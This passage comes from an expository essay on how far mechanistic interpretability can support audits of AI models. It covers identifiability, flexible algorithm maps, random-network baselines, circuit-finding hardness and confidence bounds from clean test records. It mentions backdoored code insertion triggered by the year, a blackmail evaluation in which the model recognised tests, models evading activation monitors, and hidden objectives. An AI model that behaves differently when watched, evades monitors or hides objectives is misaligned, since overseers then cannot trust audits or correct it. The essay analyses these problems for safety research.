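| Both | Writes safe code | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't |

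*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that most common questions in interpretability are not identifiable in the statistical sense, meaning that the possible observations don't single out one answer. It cites exhaustive studies of toy networks that found several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, both when researchers looked for a circuit and then interpreted it, and when they started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network.

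Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation e as a simpler model that predicts the results of experiments on the network. Its error is

L(e) = average over q of D(result of q on the network, e's prediction for q)

where each q is an experiment, such as removing a neuron, and D measures how far the prediction is from the result. The question is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed explanations has the lowest error, ignoring harmless differences such as a rotation of the space. In the table, the circuit test used only one row for each circuit, so both circuits had zero error. With all four rows, only "either is enough" does.

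Identifiability therefore depends on the experiments, the allowed explanations and the measure of error as well as on the network. Méloux and colleagues say that it isn't an intrinsic property of the model. This makes non-uniqueness weak evidence for a fixed limit, because a researcher can often remove it by asking a more precise question. For example, the effect of deleting p on a given set of prompts has one correct value, though that value doesn't establish that the behaviour is located in p.

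But this precision requires a table that doubles in length with each added neuron. Two neurons need four rows, and 20 would need about a million. An auditor who can't try every combination has to choose some, and two explanations that match on those may differ on the rest.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

A researcher who starts with an algorithm needs a map between its steps and the network's activations. To test the map, the researcher replaces the value of one step with the value it takes on another input, and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy.

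A sufficiently flexible map can pass this test without revealing anything. Suppose a network reports whether two bits, a and b, are equal, and its hidden layer has a different point for each of the four inputs. A "copying" algorithm would store a and later compare it with b. A "matching" algorithm would immediately work out whether the bits are equal and store the result. A lookup table can translate the same four points into either algorithm:

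| Hidden point for (a, b) | Copying: stored a, with b left over | Matching: stored result, with a left over |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | equal, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | different, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | different, 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | equal, 1 |

For the input (0, 0), replacing the copying algorithm's stored 0 with 1 gives "1, 0", which translates back to the hidden point for (1, 0). The network then outputs "different", as predicted. Replacing the matching algorithm's "equal" with "different" gives "different, 0", which translates back to the hidden point for (0, 1), and the network again outputs "different". Every other swap works too, so both algorithms get a perfect score. The table would work wherever the four points lay, so the score reflects the table more than the network.

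*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If a network and an algorithm solve the same task, a perfect map between them exists under fairly mild conditions. The network must keep different inputs distinct at every layer, be able to produce every answer from some state of each layer, and have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The proof also requires the set of possible inputs to be countable, which is true of text.

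Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. They gave Pythia language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Using an eight-layer network as the map, they could match this model almost perfectly to an algorithm for the task at every stage of training, including before training began.

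Restricting the map rules out many of these matches. Suppose the four hidden points in the example lie at the corners of a square, with a as the horizontal coordinate and b as the vertical one. A linear map can read off a, so it fits the copying algorithm. But no straight line separates the two "equal" corners from the two "different" ones, so no linear map fits the matching algorithm. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only late in training, around the time the model learned the task.

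However, the restriction has to suit the network. A linear map can isolate the plane that contains a circle of months, but it would miss information that the network encodes in a more complex way. Sutter and colleagues' dilemma is that a restricted map may miss real structure, an unrestricted map can find structure anywhere, and there is no agreed rule for choosing between them.

New inputs provide a better test than accuracy alone. The flexible map's accuracy was low on test sentences with names that were not in its training data. It had learned to produce the right answers for particular names without learning how the network handles names in general.

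Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) centre their reply on this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that simple definitions of computation make it far too easy for a physical system to count as running a program. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even when the map is contrived. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't observed.

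Their example is a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgements, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If they failed, that explanation would be wrong or too broad. Similarly, Geiger and colleagues cite work in which linear maps to a model's intermediate steps helped predict its answers to variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

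The theorem therefore shows that a perfect score under an unrestricted map doesn't prove that a network implements an algorithm. It leaves open whether trained networks have algorithms that people can find. The test on new inputs is also more relevant to an auditor, who worries about what a model will do outside the audit.

### Testing explanations against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Méloux and colleagues refer to the salmon in their title because several interpretability methods also give plausible results on random networks, including sparse autoencoders, as described in an earlier section.

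They propose applying the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights. If T is the method's score, such as a probe's accuracy, then

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

estimates how often a random network would do as well. With 20 copies, a trained network that beats them all gets p = 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random copy matches it, p rises to 0.095.

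Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks, with 20 random copies in each:

| What the probe looked for | Result against random guessing | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive, in BERT | Better at every layer | No layer clearly better |
| Parts of speech, in BERT | Positive findings at many layers | Only the middle layers clearly better |
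| Where places are in the world, in Pythia 160M | Much better, even from the starting vectors | Final layers clearly better |

For the place names, the random copies kept the trained model's starting vectors, which already contain some geographical information, so the test could separate that information from what the later layers add.

BERT's layers may still contain information about sentiment despite the film-review result. With so few random copies, one that does well is enough to make a layer fail, and BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in later layers. Passing the test is "a very low bar", according to Méloux and colleagues. In the example with p and q, a random network would probably not insert vulnerable code in 2024, so both incomplete circuits could pass easily. The comparison can rule out explanations that don't depend on training, but it can't show which of the remaining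 ones is correct.

### Problems that are hard only in the worst case

Even when one circuit is clearly the best, finding it could take too long. Suppose an output needs six signals, and three neurons supply them. Neuron A supplies signals 1 to 4, neuron B supplies 1, 2 and 5, and neuron C supplies 3, 4 and 6. An obvious search would repeatedly add the neuron that supplies the most missing signals. It would choose A first and then need both B and C, although B and C alone supply all six signals.

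Trying every combination would find the smaller circuit, but each extra neuron doubles the number of combinations, and 200 neurons have about 10⁶⁰. Computer scientists call this problem set cover, and no known method solves every case quickly. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that many circuit-finding problems in neural networks are computationally hard in the worst case, and that even a good approximation is infeasible for some basic ones.

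"Hard in the worst case" means that no method is fast on every possible network, usually assuming that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe. A proof can use networks designed to be difficult, such as one that encodes a set-cover puzzle. Trained networks aren't designed to be difficult, and they may have far more structure. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a fast method found a small circuit for subject-verb agreement. An auditor also rarely needs the smallest circuit; in the example above, three neurons would do nearly as well as two.

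Worst-case hardness doesn't rule out formal guarantees for particular networks or narrower questions. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

The reply is weakest when something makes the hard cases more likely. If a developer trains a network against a monitor, or a model learns to evade one, the relevant circuits could become harder to find without anyone intending it. Networks can also, in theory, have properties that no efficient audit could detect, though this doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

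### What a clean record can establish

Claims that something is absent raise a separate problem, which would remain even if every tool worked perfectly on the inputs auditors tried. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs, and auditors test n independent inputs and find nothing. The probability of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set

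(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a network passes n tests without a failure, auditors can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. More clean tests lower this bound but never bring it to zero. After 300, it is 1%. After a million, it is three in a million, which would still allow about 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

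The bound applies only to inputs like those the auditors sampled. If Claude Sonnet 4.5's 180 runs without blackmail had been independent samples, the upper bound on its blackmail rate would be about 1.7%. But the runs came from only six prompts, and the model often recognised the test. When researchers removed the directions related to testing, the rate rose to 7.2%.

The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction s of failures, the bound becomes 3/(sn). With s = 0.5, they need twice as many tests for the same bound. If the model always recognises tests and never misbehaves during them, s is zero and no number of tests gives a bound.

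An internal readout can help because a model may represent an objective far more often than it acts on it, as J-lens results suggested for the model with the planted reward-bias objective. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. They also believe that a readout would reveal such an objective on at least one input in ten and would never give a false alarm. A model with the objective would then produce 30 clean readouts in a row at most 4.2% of the time, so after 30 clean readouts the auditors' estimate would fall to about 0.5% or less. If the model rarely misbehaves, finding the objective by testing behaviour alone might take millions of tests.

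The unexplained part of the network limits this advantage. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an objective, if it exists, lies entirely in the part that the readout can't show. Thirty clean readouts then leave about a 4.5% probability of a hidden objective, and even an unlimited number would leave 4.3%. Further readouts add little because they all miss the same part of the network, so a tool that misses different parts would help more.

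These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. We can't work them out from the share of variance that a readout leaves out. For instance, most of an activation lies outside the J-space, but that remainder could be mostly grammar or could include the one thing an auditor needs to see.

Even a perfect readout of activations would miss an objective that stayed dormant on every test input. The weights would still contain the mechanism for that objective, so methods that decompose weights have a theoretical advantage, but at present they also leave part of the network unexplained.

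Seth and Sankarapu's proposed pilot avoids this problem by narrowing the claim. A developer would have to state that a model reliably does something in a given context, such as refusing detailed help with making biological weapons, and a verifier would check this on inputs the verifier controls. Claims that can't be tested this way are out of scope. The pilot could therefore produce useful evidence about refusals without verifying that a model has no hidden objective.

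### Could people understand what a perfect tool would find?

All of this assumes that an accurate explanation would make sense to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) examine that assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use "alien concepts" to mean concepts that matter to a model's computation but that people couldn't understand even with effort and good explanations. A chess program might rely on a pattern that no player has named, but that pattern isn't an alien concept if players can learn to recognise it from examples.

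Their principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that such concepts pose little obstacle. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity, given enough time, memory aids and other tools. The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other with enough time and memory, and by analogy, perhaps any mind that can explain things in general can also understand the explanations that others use.

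Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak form of the principle to succeed, but they don't argue that the principle is true. They leave defining the complexity classes and proving the principle to future work. Until someone defines those classes, the principle is hard to refute, because a believer can always say that a concept nobody understands belongs in a higher class or needs more time to be understood.

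One objection is that an explanation could be correct and still give people no insight. Méloux and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. With memory aids, someone might be able to check a million steps one by one and still be unable to predict what the whole system will do next.

Other critics doubt that there is a stable mechanism to understand. In experiments on the language model Chinchilla 7B, later layers often compensated when researchers removed an earlier one, typically restoring about 70% of the lost effect. In a contest between an attacker and a monitor that read the network's activations, the defender retrained the monitor after each attack, yet the attacker found a new way to make harmful behaviour look benign more than 70 times. If a network can produce one behaviour through many different internal patterns,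 understanding one of them may not be enough to predict or control the behaviour.

These results make the principle less useful to an auditor, who would need to know that no further patterns remain. They don't refute it, because people might understand each pattern separately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that mechanistic explanations cover a single model, whereas people mostly use systems that combine models with tools, memory and other models. A complete account of one model might not explain what a group of them does.

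The strong and weak forms have very different consequences for audits. If people could understand most of what matters in a model, they could probably diagnose many failures. But a claim that the model has no hidden objective also depends on the parts they couldn't understand. Still, an auditor doesn't need to understand every concept. A model's way of recognising protein shapes could be incomprehensible even if its intention to deceive its developers was easy to describe.

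### Access, instruments and inference

Some obstacles would disappear with a contract, while others would remain with perfect tools:

| Obstacle | Kind | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers can't read a closed model's activations or weights | Access | Contracts, laws and secure enclaves |
| Readouts leave much of the network unexplained | Instruments | Better methods or more readable architectures |
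| Finding the best circuit can take too long | Instruments, with a proven worst-case limit | Fast approximations where trained networks allow them |
| Several explanations fit the same evidence | Inference | More interventions and more precise questions |
| A flexible map fits any algorithm | Inference | Restricted maps and tests on new inputs |
| A clean record doesn't cover untested inputs | Inference | Better sampling, or a narrower claim |

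Limited access is the easiest part of the audit gap to explain, and its causes are partly legal and partly engineering. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and small-scale patching are feasible today inside secure enclaves for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For models with more than 405 billion, they consider full patching aspirational because current enclaves can't run such models without prohibitive overhead. That engineering limit could change with the hardware.

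The limits of current tools probably explain much of what auditors miss once they have access, since better tools have repeatedly made the same networks easier to read. But none of the evidence shows that this progress will extend to every network or every behaviour. The proofs don't establish a limit on how well trained networks can be read either, because they concern worst cases, unrestricted maps or questions with several valid answers.

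The firmest limit is on claims that a behaviour is absent, and it isn't specific to neural networks. An engineer who has tested 300 valves without a failure faces the same 1% bound. The problem is worse for a language model because the range of possible inputs is enormous and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. An auditor with a complete and correct account of the weights could in principle rule out a behaviour without testing every input. Such an account hasn't been proved impossible for an ordinary trained network, but nobody has produced one for a frontier model.
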